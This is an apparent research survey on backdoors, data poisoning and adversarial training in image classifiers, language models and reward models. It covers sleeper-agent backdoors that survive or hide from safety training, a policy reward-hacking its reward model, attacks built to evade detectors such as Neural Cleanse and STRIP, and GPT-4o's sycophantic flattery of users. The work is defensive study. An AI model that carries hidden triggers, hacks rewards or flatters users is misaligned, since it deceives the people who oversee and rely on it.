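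Zhao and colleagues argue that the network has learned a kind of backdoor. The single-step attack uses the correct label to calculate its changes to the image, which come to contain a pattern that reveals the class. The network then learns to rely on this pattern instead of the image's content. Like delusive poison, the pattern agrees with the label and is easier to learn than the object in the picture. Further training on clean images restored the network's robustness only temporarily. A penalty on unusually large or small weights prevented the problem more reliably.

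### Removing the backdoor afterwards

The backdoors that adversarial training strengthened were also easier to remove. Weng and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, which searches a trained network for a small image change that sends many images to one class, treats that change as a likely trigger, and trains the network to ignore it. When the trigger was a complex watermark, Neural Cleanse reduced the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 39.3% after ordinary training and from 92.7% to 1.2% after adversarial training. On ImageNet, the same trigger's success rate fell from 96.3% to 39.8% after ordinary training and from 49.7% to 4.0% after adversarial training.

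In this comparison, the poisoned images had wrong labels for the ordinary networks and correct labels for the adversarially trained ones, so the labels may explain some of the difference. Adversarial training still seems to have helped, because the trigger recovered from the adversarially trained ImageNet network looked much more like the real watermark than the one from the ordinary network.

Filtering poisoned images out of the data before training became harder. Weng and colleagues tested two methods that detect unusual internal activations among the target class's images. At CIFAR-10 poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%, the poisoned images made up 50%, 10% and 5% of the target class. With correct labels and adversarial training, 50.1%, 10.6% and 5.2% of the images that the first method removed were poisoned, about the same as if it had picked images from the class at random. The labels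 may again be part of the reason, since poisoned images with correct labels look more like the rest of their class.

Adversarial images can also help remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, attacked clean and backdoored CIFAR-10 networks without aiming for any particular class. The clean network's mistakes were spread almost evenly over the ten classes, while most of the backdoored network's mistakes fell in the attacker's target class. The backdoored network's internal representations of adversarial images were also similar to those of images with the trigger. The search for adversarial images had led to the backdoor, much as contestants looking for harmful strings in poisoned language models sometimes found the planted trigger.

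Niu and colleagues repair the network by fine-tuning it on these adversarial images with the correct labels, which breaks the link between trigger-like features and the target class. Once the backdoor has faded, the same procedure becomes ordinary adversarial training and makes the network more robust. They also filter suspected poisoned images out of the small dataset used for the repair. This filtering may explain why adversarial images remove a backdoor here but strengthened one for Weng and colleagues, whose networks were trained on poisoned images throughout.

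Whether adversarial training makes a backdoor easier to detect depends on the detector. Berta and colleagues compared suspicious networks with a small collection of known clean and backdoored ones. On CIFAR-10, their method misclassified two of 28 networks after ordinary training and none after adversarial training. An established detector that looks for small triggers did poorly after ordinary training and no better than guessing after adversarial training, because natural photographs contain no small trigger. Berta and colleagues' method also requires the clean training data and the full training recipe, which an outside tester would often lack.

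## Adversarial training of language models and reward models

Adversarial training weakened backdoors in image classifiers when the training attack could imitate or disrupt the trigger. A language model's trigger can be almost any phrase, style or fact in the prompt, so a developer who doesn't know it is unlikely to include it in training. The developer can still search for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to respond well to them. This might remove a backdoor, leave it untouched, or narrow it so that tests no longer find it but the attacker can still use it.

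### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave language models backdoors and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One model behaved harmfully only when the prompt indicated a particular year. The backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training. According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but kept the harmful behaviour.

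One plausible reason is that a backdoor can often be activated by prompts that merely resemble its trigger, and an automated search is much more likely to find one of these than the trigger itself. In one of Souly and colleagues' models, for instance, phrases similar to the trigger worked 7% of the time. Training on such prompts teaches the model to behave well on them but does not teach it to change its response to the exact trigger. If adversarial training only stopped similar prompts from working, the backdoor would be harder to find, but the exact trigger would work as well as before.

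### Is the backdoor gone or only suppressed?

A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found that a backdoor's durability depends on seemingly minor details. The researchers trained five Llama models to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a fixed tag appeared before the prompt, and all five did so every time. They then tried to remove the behaviour with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on ordinary helpful answers and the other on answers written in the style of a pirate.

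The models that the table calls "distilled" learned their normal behaviour from answers that a Llama model wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for updating a model's weights.

| Model | Distilled | Optimizer | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
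| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Distillation made the backdoors less durable here, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had found. The learning rate also mattered, since pirate training on the 70B models removed the behaviour in under 32 steps at one rate but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. Ordinary fine-tuning easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built. The researchers concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than the original paper suggests.

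However, a backdoor marked "gone" in the table may still be in the model. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In some runs with ordinary answers, it disappeared early in training and returned later in the same run. A single test after safety training can therefore miss a backdoor that further training would bring back.

The replication weakens the general impression that backdoors usually survive safety training. It doesn't settle whether adversarial training makes a model better at recognising its trigger, because neither kind of fine-tuning involved a search for bad behaviour.

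*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) provides newer evidence that backdoors can survive post-training. The attack poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining dataset for a 4-billion-parameter agent, which then went through harmless post-training. When the trigger was an ordinary string, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded in 92.7% of cases, or about 8% per attempt if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. An injected rare string worked in only 10.5% of cases, and the model never misbehaved on clean prompts.

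### Perturbing activations instead of prompts

Latent adversarial training (LAT) avoids the search for the right words by changing the model's internal activations directly. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version, which aims for a specific kind of failure. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a good response $y$ and a bad response $\tilde y$. Training repeats these steps:

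1. Run the model on the prompt and compute its activations at several layers.
2. Find a small change $\delta$ to those activations that makes the bad response as likely as possible.
3. Keep the change in place and adjust the model's weights to make the good response likely anyway.

If $f_\theta$ is the part of the model before the change and $g_\theta$ the part after it, the second and third steps are

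$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big), \qquad \min_\theta\, \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\, y\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that is low when the model gives the stated response, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. Sheshadri and colleagues searched for $\delta$ with projected gradient descent, the method commonly used on image classifiers. They usually changed four evenly spaced layers, and only at the prompt's token positions. They also mixed in training on ordinary data to keep the model useful.

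This could remove a backdoor without anyone knowing the trigger, because a trigger can affect the response only through the activations it produces. If the search finds a similar change in the activations, training against it should also weaken the trigger. As with image classifiers, the limit $\epsilon$ has to be large enough to allow the change that the trigger causes. The search also has to find that change, and other changes may make the model misbehave more easily.

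### LAT against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT against jailbreaks on Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3. Refusal training moves the model towards refusals and away from harmful answers. The last column shows the rates after adding two kinds of adversarial training, LAT and a similar method that perturbs the embeddings (the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens as they enter the model).

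| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With both kinds of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automated search, AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Automated search, GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

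Refusal training alone stopped every plain harmful request but made one of the jailbreaks more successful. The combined method reduced every attack's success rate and had only small side effects. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

These results don't isolate the effect of LAT, because the last column adds two methods at once. Sheshadri and colleagues made a finer comparison on Llama-2 and found that adding LAT to embedding-space training gave the best average robustness. Another method, R2D2, trains on adversarial prompts found by search. The combination of LAT and embedding-space training matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure and needed about 700 times fewer passes through the model.

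An automated grader classified each attack as a success or a failure. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes it counted were false positives, so the true attack success rates may be lower. They also found some prompts by hand that could still jailbreak the model.

### LAT against backdoors

For the backdoor test, Sheshadri and colleagues switched to the five models that Rando and colleagues had poisoned through RLHF for their trigger-finding contest. They fine-tuned these models on HH-RLHF using DPO, with and without LAT. In some runs, they also added strings that one of the contest teams had proposed as triggers. Adding these strings is close to ordinary adversarial training, since the developer trains on suspicious prompts that a search has found.

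The table gives the average reward for responses to prompts containing the real trigger, for four of the five models. A clean reward model assigned the scores, and lower scores mean more harmful responses.

| Model | Before | DPO | DPO with guessed triggers | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT and guessed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | −4.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
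| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | −4.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Across these four models, DPO raised the average reward from −8.6 to −4.7. Adding the guessed triggers raised it only to −3.0, while LAT raised it to 2.0 without any guesses. In the fifth model, DPO made the backdoor slightly stronger, and the reward stayed at −12.7 even with guessed triggers. Adding LAT to DPO with guessed triggers raised that model's reward to 2.4.

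After LAT, the trigger still lowered the reward by 1.1 to 1.7 points in models A, B and D, compared with prompts without it. These drops may not come from the backdoors, since the contest's organizers found that random strings lowered the reward by 0.2 to 3.3 points in the five original models. The drop in model C was 3.9 points, so part of its backdoor probably survived.

These results are too narrow to support Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that latent adversarial training solves the sleeper agent problem. All five backdoors came from the same training process, with a high poisoning rate of 25%. The developer also needs a rough idea of the hidden behaviour. Here the search targeted harmful responses, which the backdoors produced. It would not have targeted a backdoor that made the model praise a company, like those in PoisonBench.

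It's also unclear whether LAT removed these backdoors or suppressed them, as pirate training did. There is a hint in another experiment, where Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous knowledge, then tried to restore it by training repeatedly on two examples. On average, this recovered 75% of the lost performance in models without LAT and 60% in models with it. LAT made the forgotten knowledge harder to restore, but much of it was still there. The equivalent test for a backdoor would be to continue training the repaired model on harmless data and then try the trigger again.

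These experiments don't measure how the two kinds of robustness affect each other. The models in the jailbreak test had no planted backdoor, and the main test of the backdoored models measured responses to plain prompts with and without the trigger. The two experiments also used different training losses. Sheshadri and colleagues mention earlier work by Casper and colleagues that used an untargeted form of LAT against both backdoors and unfamiliar attacks. The natural next step would be to run the jailbreak tests on the five models poisoned through RLHF, before and after their repair.

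LAT might strengthen a backdoor if the developer used poisoned data to repair the model. In a poisoned pair, the label favours the harmful response, so LAT would search for activations that make the model refuse, then train it to give the harmful answer anyway. This is a prediction from the training objective, not an experimental result, but it resembles what happened in image classifiers, where adversarial training strengthened backdoors when the poisoned images stayed in the training data.

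### Do different backdoors use the same internal features?

LAT would be more likely to remove unknown backdoors if they all worked in a similar way inside the model. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, used supervised fine-tuning or direct edits to a model's weights to plant backdoors with different triggers and effects. They found that many of these backdoors worked in partly similar ways inside the model.

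Researchers analysed activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They ran a clean and a backdoored copy of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features that differed most. They did this for three backdoors, and five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

Next, they increased or decreased these features in models with four other backdoors. Decreasing one feature reduced the success of two backdoors, by 96% for one that misclassified film reviews and by 79% for one that gave unsafe advice when the prompt named a particular country. Increasing a different feature produced the same two behaviours on 89% and 78% of prompts without a trigger. The features had much less influence on a backdoor planted by editing weights, where the most effective one reduced success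 by 42%.

A more general direction in the activations separates aligned from misaligned behaviour. Adding this direction made the review backdoor's behaviour appear on every clean prompt, but removing it reduced the backdoor's success by only 4%. The model could evidently produce the same bad output through more than one internal mechanism. LAT's search could find one mechanism while the trigger uses another, and the model would then learn to resist the search but still respond to the trigger.

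The shared features can also help prevent a backdoor from forming. Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed them during fine-tuning on poisoned data, using concept ablation fine-tuning. This cut the backdoor's success rate from 95% to 3% when Qwen3-8B was trained to answer harmful requests, but only from 32% to 29% when a small Gemma model was trained to give unsafe advice. The method doesn't require the trigger or any poisoned examples, but the developer has to build a few known backdoors first to find the features.

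The features were less useful for detection. A classifier trained on one backdoor was tested on prompts triggering others. Given one triggered and one clean prompt, it would pick out the triggered one 60% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by guessing.

Mahmoud and colleagues call one of their backdoors a jailbreak, but it needs a trigger, so their results don't show whether ordinary jailbreaks use the same features. Backdoors that cause needless refusals were especially hard to suppress, probably because they overlap with the model's ordinary safety mechanisms. If so, suppressing the shared features during safety training might also keep the model from learning legitimate refusals, making the model easier to jailbreak.

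### Teaching a model to ignore irrelevant text

Consistency training is a newer defence that depends even more on the model already being sound. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) take a plain request and add text that might mislead the model, such as a jailbreak or a user's wrong opinion. In one version, they train the model to answer the altered request as it had answered the plain one. In the other, they train it to have similar internal activations on both requests. Both versions made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to misleading text, and matching the answers worked better against jailbreaks.

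Consistency training uses the model's own answers as the correct ones, so it can only extend good behaviour the model already has to more prompts. If poisoned data has taught the model to answer plain harmful requests, as in Yoon and colleagues' attack, consistency training would teach it to answer the same requests inside a jailbreak.

A backdoor is different because the model still refuses harmful requests that lack the trigger. Training might teach the model to ignore irrelevant text in general, which might include the trigger, or to ignore only the kinds of text used in training. Irpan and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy and jailbreaks don't show which happens, but running the same training on a backdoored model would.

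### When the policy attacks the reward model

During RLHF, the policy can act as an attacker on the reward model, raising its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes instead of writing better responses. This is called reward hacking. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) introduced Adv-RM, which searches for such mistakes in advance and trains the reward model to correct them.

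The difficulty is knowing that a high-scoring response is really bad without asking a person. Adv-RM uses a second reward model as a check. It trains an adversarial policy to write responses that the target model scores highly and the second model scores poorly. With $R_1$ as the target's score and $R_2$ as the second model's, the adversarial policy's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) \quad \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x),$$

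where $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives an ordinary model's responses to the same prompt. Responses below this threshold always earn less. The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12, so the search strongly favours responses that the second model considers bad. Without the threshold, the attack never succeeded in a controlled test.

For three leading reward models, human judges agreed that the adversarial responses were worse than ordinary ones in 100%, 83% and 79% of about 50 comparisons per model. One model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between models, so the weaknesses were mostly specific to each model.

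Bukharin and colleagues repair a reward model by pairing each bad response with an ordinary one and labeling the ordinary response as better. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. They then attack the new model and repeat the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

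A policy could also train against the repaired reward models for two to three times as many steps before its responses began to deteriorate. The process used three times as much computing power as ordinary RLHF. The attack failed after two rounds, which is encouraging because each round targeted the newly trained model, but a different kind of search might still find weaknesses.

### What if the reward models were poisoned?

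Bukharin and colleagues didn't test Adv-RM on poisoned reward models, but its formula suggests how it would behave on them. Suppose a prompt contains a backdoor trigger. A clean reward model scores a harmful response −1 and a safe one 1, while a poisoned model swaps these scores. Let $\lambda$ be 10.

If only the target is poisoned, a harmful response earns the adversarial policy $1 + 10 = 11$. The search is likely to find such responses, and Adv-RM will label them as worse than ordinary ones, which counteracts the poison. If both models are poisoned, the same response earns $1 - 10 = -9$, and the search avoids it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that Adv-RM can miss bad responses if all the reward models score them highly. In their controlled test, they trained the two models on the same data in different orders, so poison in that data would have reached both.

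The worst case may be a clean target and a poisoned second model. A safe response then earns 11, and if the target scores it above average, Adv-RM can add it to the training data as an example of a bad response. The ordinary response in the pair is probably also safe, because the clean target must score it above average too. Even so, the new data would train the target to score some safe responses lower when the trigger is present, so a backdoor in one reward model could partly spread to another.

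Even when the search finds the backdoor, the added pairs may be too few to remove it. Rando and Tramèr's attack used about 2,130 poisoned comparisons at the 5% rate. If Adv-RM's 1,000 pairs covered the prompts evenly, about 50 would contain the trigger, and about 98% of the triggered comparisons would still label the harmful response as better. The search might concentrate on triggered prompts, where the two models' scores differ most, but even if all 1,000 pairs contained the trigger, the poisoned examples would outnumber them by more than two to one. A developer who suspects poisoning would therefore do better to use the search to find the corrupted data and delete it.

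### Reward models trained on noisy labels

The opposite question is whether ordinary label noise makes a reward model easier to exploit. The reward model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* scored 0.843 on RewardBench without added noise, 0.804 with a quarter of its labels replaced at random, and 0.757 with half replaced.

The noise was milder than these percentages suggest. Each label was on a seven-point scale from "much worse" to "much better", and a replacement could land anywhere on it, so a replaced label pointed the wrong way only three times in seven. Replacing 25% of the labels reversed about 11% of them, and replacing 50% reversed about 21%. Small differences between the scores mean little. In another series, the researchers moved labels by a single step, which can't reverse a preference, and the scores still ranged from 0.808 to 0.846 with no clear pattern.

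More importantly, RewardBench doesn't include responses written to exploit the model being tested, and its scores are a poor measure of adversarial robustness. Bukharin and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model scored 0.833 on RewardBench and one trained with Adv-RM scored 0.840, although the second was much harder to exploit. We therefore can't tell from the noisy models' scores whether label noise made the models easier to exploit.

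Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, came closer to testing this. They used a large reward model as the source of true preferences and trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In the noisy version, 33.6% of the labels differed from the true preference. They then generated 8,192 responses to each test prompt and had the smaller models choose the best from groups of various sizes. Choosing from a larger group puts more pressure on the reward model, because the group is more likely to include a response that the model overrates.

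The highest attainable true reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Noisy labels made the pattern somewhat less regular but didn't change its general form.

However, Aouad and colleagues mainly measure the true reward at the best group size, which shows how well a noisy reward model can work if the developer stops optimizing at the right moment, but not how bad the results get if the developer continues. Their candidates were also ordinary responses from a single model, whereas Adv-RM's adversarial policy can learn to write strange responses that an ordinary model might not produce even once in 8,192 attempts.

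A direct test would run the Adv-RM attack on reward models trained with different amounts of label noise. The attack success rate would be a poor measure because noise couldn't raise it. The attack already succeeded on every test prompt against an ordinary reward model in Bukharin and colleagues' controlled setting. An experimenter could instead measure how many training steps the adversarial policy needs before it succeeds, or how many rounds of Adv-RM training it takes to make the attack fail.

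## Whether the two dangers belong in one threat model

Before developers test whether two defences affect each other, they need a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants and can do. Research on corrupted feedback and research on adversarial inputs mostly use separate threat models because, according to Niu and colleagues, the first attack happens during training and the second happens afterwards. Testing against one kind of attacker at a time is simpler, but it can miss an attacker who uses both methods.

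### Four situations

A threat model for this subject needs to state the attacker's goal, access, knowledge, budget and timing. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, sorts attacks by goal, knowledge and capability. Budget should be listed separately because a defence that withstands 100 poisoned examples may fail against 2,000. Timing should be too, because a developer can inspect training data for weeks, but a model has to answer a prompt in seconds.

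A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design, while a black-box attacker knows little beyond what they can infer from the model's replies. Cinà and colleagues add that some poisoning attacks work only if the attacker knows in advance which inputs the attack should affect.

| Situation | Goal | Access | Knowledge | Budget | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
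| Honest but noisy raters | None | Labels | Irrelevant | Set by the error rate | Before training |
| Attacker with feedback access only | Change how the model answers other people | Labels, sometimes whole records | Often little about the model | Number or share of records | Before training |
| Attacker with prompt access only | Get a forbidden response | The model's input | From replies only to full access | Attempts and computing power | After release |
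| Attacker with both | Plant a weakness and use it | Labels or records, then the input | Knows the trigger | Records and attempts | Before training and after release |

Honest raters' errors don't adapt to a defence, so the average damage a developer measures from them should stay about the same until the raters or the tasks change. But an attacker can study the defence and look for its worst case, which makes an average over past attacks a poor guide to the next one.

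An attacker who can only corrupt feedback needs the corrupted feedback to affect the model's replies to prompts that other people write, as a company would if it wanted a chatbot to recommend its products to strangers. An attacker who can only write prompts can't change the model, but can try again after each refusal and learn a little from every reply. An attacker who can do both can create a weakness during training and use it later, which requires waiting but no skill at finding jailbreaks.

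### How surveys divide the field

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative models, they put poisoning under supply-chain attacks and give separate sections to attacks by the user and attacks through instructions hidden in outside material. A backdoor that works as a universal jailbreak, like Rando and Tramèr's, goes under poisoning. If attacks were grouped by goal, it would be grouped with ordinary jailbreaks, because both are used to get around restrictions set by the system's owner, which the taxonomy calls misuse.

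The taxonomy leaves out failures that involve no adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. It therefore excludes honest raters' mistakes, even though these can end up in the same dataset as an attacker's labels.

Fendley and colleagues limit their review to attacks on training, including fine-tuning. They describe each attack by the examples it poisons, the trigger, the behaviour it produces, and how the attacker delivers it, for instance by tampering with the data alone or with the training procedure too. They then measure an attack in six ways:

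- how often it succeeds
- how well the poisoned model performs on clean inputs
- how much poison the attack needs
- whether it survives further training and defences
- whether the labels look correct to a person
- how hard the poison is to detect

Resistance to jailbreaks is not on this list, but it would fit the framework of Fendley and colleagues, which allows several measures of how a poisoned model differs from a clean one on clean inputs. The success rate of ordinary jailbreaks could be one of them. Researchers could also record whether a backdoor survives adversarial training as part of its persistence. A joint test would therefore need few new concepts, but it would need measurements that poisoning studies have usually left out.

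*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) covers a system's whole life, from data collection to maintenance. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger by accident, so honest mistakes can count. It lists seven kinds of attacker, from people who can only send prompts to privileged insiders, and notes that one person can be several of these. For example, someone might begin as an ordinary user, plant text on a public web page, wait for the system to retrieve it, and use the result to gain further access.

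### One user can hold both channels

One argument for a shared threat model is that the same person can often both send prompts and supply feedback, as in chatbots with rating buttons. Cinà and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a case of poisoning in practice. Tay was meant to learn language from its users, so their messages served as both inputs and training data, and it learned offensive statements from them.

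Some developers now train on live use much faster. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model on billions of tokens from user interactions and produces a new version about every five hours. Cursor reported that users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, according to daily.dev's summary, *Improving Composer through real time RL*. Such gains give developers a commercial reason to build systems in which everyone who writes a prompt may also be supplying training data.

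However, poisoning feedback takes much more effort than jailbreaking. A jailbreaker needs only one account and one successful attempt, whereas Rando and Tramèr's attacker needed about 2,130 poisoned comparisons. Developers who use paid annotators can check their identities and compare their work. If anyone can submit ratings, developers can still limit how much each account influences training. An attacker who can already jailbreak the model also has little reason to poison it.

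The last point is weaker than it looks because it depends on jailbreaks staying easy to find. Suppose, with invented figures, that finding a working jailbreak takes 10 hours and planting a working backdoor takes 200. A new defence then raises the time needed for a jailbreak to 1,000 hours. An attacker with only prompt access now has to work a hundred times as long. An attacker who can also poison the training data switches to planting a backdoor, which takes 200 hours. A developer who considered only jailbreaks would therefore overestimate the defence's benefit against this second attacker fivefold.

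The same example shows when a harmful interaction matters. If the defence also made backdoors easier to plant and cut their cost from 200 hours to 50, the attacker with both channels would still pay 50 hours instead of the original 10. The developer would be worse off overall only if poisoning became cheaper than the cheapest attack had been before the defence. (This leaves out one advantage of a backdoor, which is that its owner can use it many times.)

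### A backdoor has to get past two defences

A backdoor attacker needs access during both training and deployment, which seems a strong reason to study the two stages together. But this also gives defenders two chances to stop the attack, which can be a reason to treat the stages separately. Suppose data screening removes 90% of planted backdoors, and a filter on incoming prompts stops 90% of triggers. If the two defences fail independently, only 1% of attacks get through, and the teams that run them don't need to coordinate.

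Detection and repair also differ between the two stages. Before training, a developer can search the data slowly and repeatedly and compare records from many annotators, whereas a deployed filter checks one conversation at a time. Blocking a known jailbreak may take hours, while removing a backdoor may require retraining the model.

Whether the two dangers belong in one threat model depends on whether the defences against them fail independently. *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples*, by Liu, Khalil and colleagues, presents AdvTrojan, an attack on image classifiers designed to make the defences fail together. The attacker poisons 10% to 20% of the training examples. The resulting network resists adversarial images like an adversarially trained network, but when those images also contain the attacker's trigger, it is as easy to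 fool as a network with no defence. The trigger alone doesn't change the network's accuracy.

| Test images | MNIST | FMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 82.1% | 89.3% |
| Adversarial, with the trigger in a random position | 90.8% | 69.8% | 39.8% |
| Adversarial, with the trigger as planted | 1.3% | 2.5% | 0.3% |

The table gives the poisoned network's accuracy on FMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. A tester who tried only adversarial images would see roughly the accuracy of an honestly trained robust network, which Liu and colleagues call fake robustness. A tester who knew the trigger would have to combine it with adversarial images to expose the attack, because they would see nothing wrong with the trigger alone.

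Backdoor detectors also did badly. Neural Cleanse, the trigger search that Weng and colleagues used, flagged one of ten classes on MNIST, one on FMNIST and none on CIFAR-10. STRIP, another established detector, blends each incoming image with clean ones and checks whether a trigger seems to control the predictions. At a false positive rate of 2%, it missed 80% of the combined attack's images on MNIST and all of them on CIFAR-10. Against an ordinary backdoor, it missed 1.1% on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10.

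Liu and colleagues then tried combining the two detectors, a defence other researchers had proposed for an earlier joint attack. It missed every attack image on all three datasets, so it did worse than STRIP alone. The combined defence first uses Neural Cleanse to reconstruct the trigger, and a bad reconstruction made the second step fail.

They also adapted Neural Cleanse to search for a trigger that, like this one, makes the network vulnerable to adversarial changes. That failed as well, because the search had to cover both the trigger and the adversarial change. With a correct shared threat model, the defender knew what to look for but still had no good way to find it.

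AdvTrojan is strong evidence against assuming that separate defences fail independently, but it requires more access than most annotators have. Its poisoned labels assign a probability to every class, while a preference annotator only picks the better of two responses. Liu and colleagues also describe attackers who can alter the model during training, such as insiders and people who share modified models online. The experiments used image classifiers, most of them small.

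A comparable language model would refuse harmful requests containing only a jailbreak or only the trigger, but comply with requests containing both. It would therefore pass separate tests for jailbreaks and for backdoors. Murphy and colleagues' jailbreak-tuning comes closest to this among the attacks on language models described so far, because it combines a jailbreak prompt with poisoned training, but their attacker controlled the whole fine-tuning dataset.

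### Defences can change each other

Another argument for sharing a threat model is that a defence at one stage can alter the risk at the other, as when Weng and colleagues' adversarial training strengthened backdoors. A weakness planted during training can also help to detect attacks on the finished model. Niu and colleagues mention an earlier defence in which the developer deliberately plants a "trapdoor" in an image classifier. The search for adversarial images tends to end near the trapdoor, where the developer can recognize them.

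The detectors that developers put around language models raise the same issue. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that retraining a jailbreak detector on collected attacks can introduce poisoned data. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor in such a detector tended to lower its resistance to some other adversarial prompts, though not always noticeably.

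A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that it calls for joint tests, not a joint threat model, because the remedies hardly overlap. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list refusal training, rate limits, output filtering, abuse monitoring and prompt-injection detectors as defences against someone who can only send prompts. Their defences against someone who can influence training data are records of where data came from, removal of duplicates, signed datasets, scans for poison and private test sets. No defence appears on both lists, and different teams would normally do the work.

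Putting both dangers in one threat model could also hide which defence failed. Suppose a joint test finds that 10% of attempted backdoor attacks succeed. Data screening might have removed 90% of the backdoors while the prompt filter did nothing, or the screening might have missed every backdoor while the filter blocked 90% of the triggers. The test result is the same in both cases, although the developer needs a better filter in the first and better screening in the second.

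This justifies reporting results separately for each stage, but it does little to justify treating the attackers as separate. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang themselves argue that defences against single problems rarely combine well. If the threat model leaves out an attacker with access to both feedback and prompts, neither team has a reason to run the test that would catch AdvTrojan.

### Feedback that misleads without an attacker

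Random noise is the hardest case to fit into a shared threat model, because it has no attacker. Preparing for the worst case can also do harm when the real problem is ordinary error. Trim-K, for example, removes the most influential preference pairs whether or not anyone has tampered with them. But a threat model that includes only attackers can miss serious failures, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025.

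That month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

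OpenAI's explanation involves no attacker. Someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may be accurately reporting that they liked it, and the error is then in treating the rating as a judgement that the answer was good. Collecting more ratings can average out accidental clicks, but not a common taste for agreement, which keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

OpenAI's user test before release probably shared the new reward's bias, because it used measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a small number of users. Other evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user.

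OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It now plans to be able to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether the update made GPT-4o easier to jailbreak. The episode is therefore evidence that honest feedback can mislead training, but not that such training makes a model more vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

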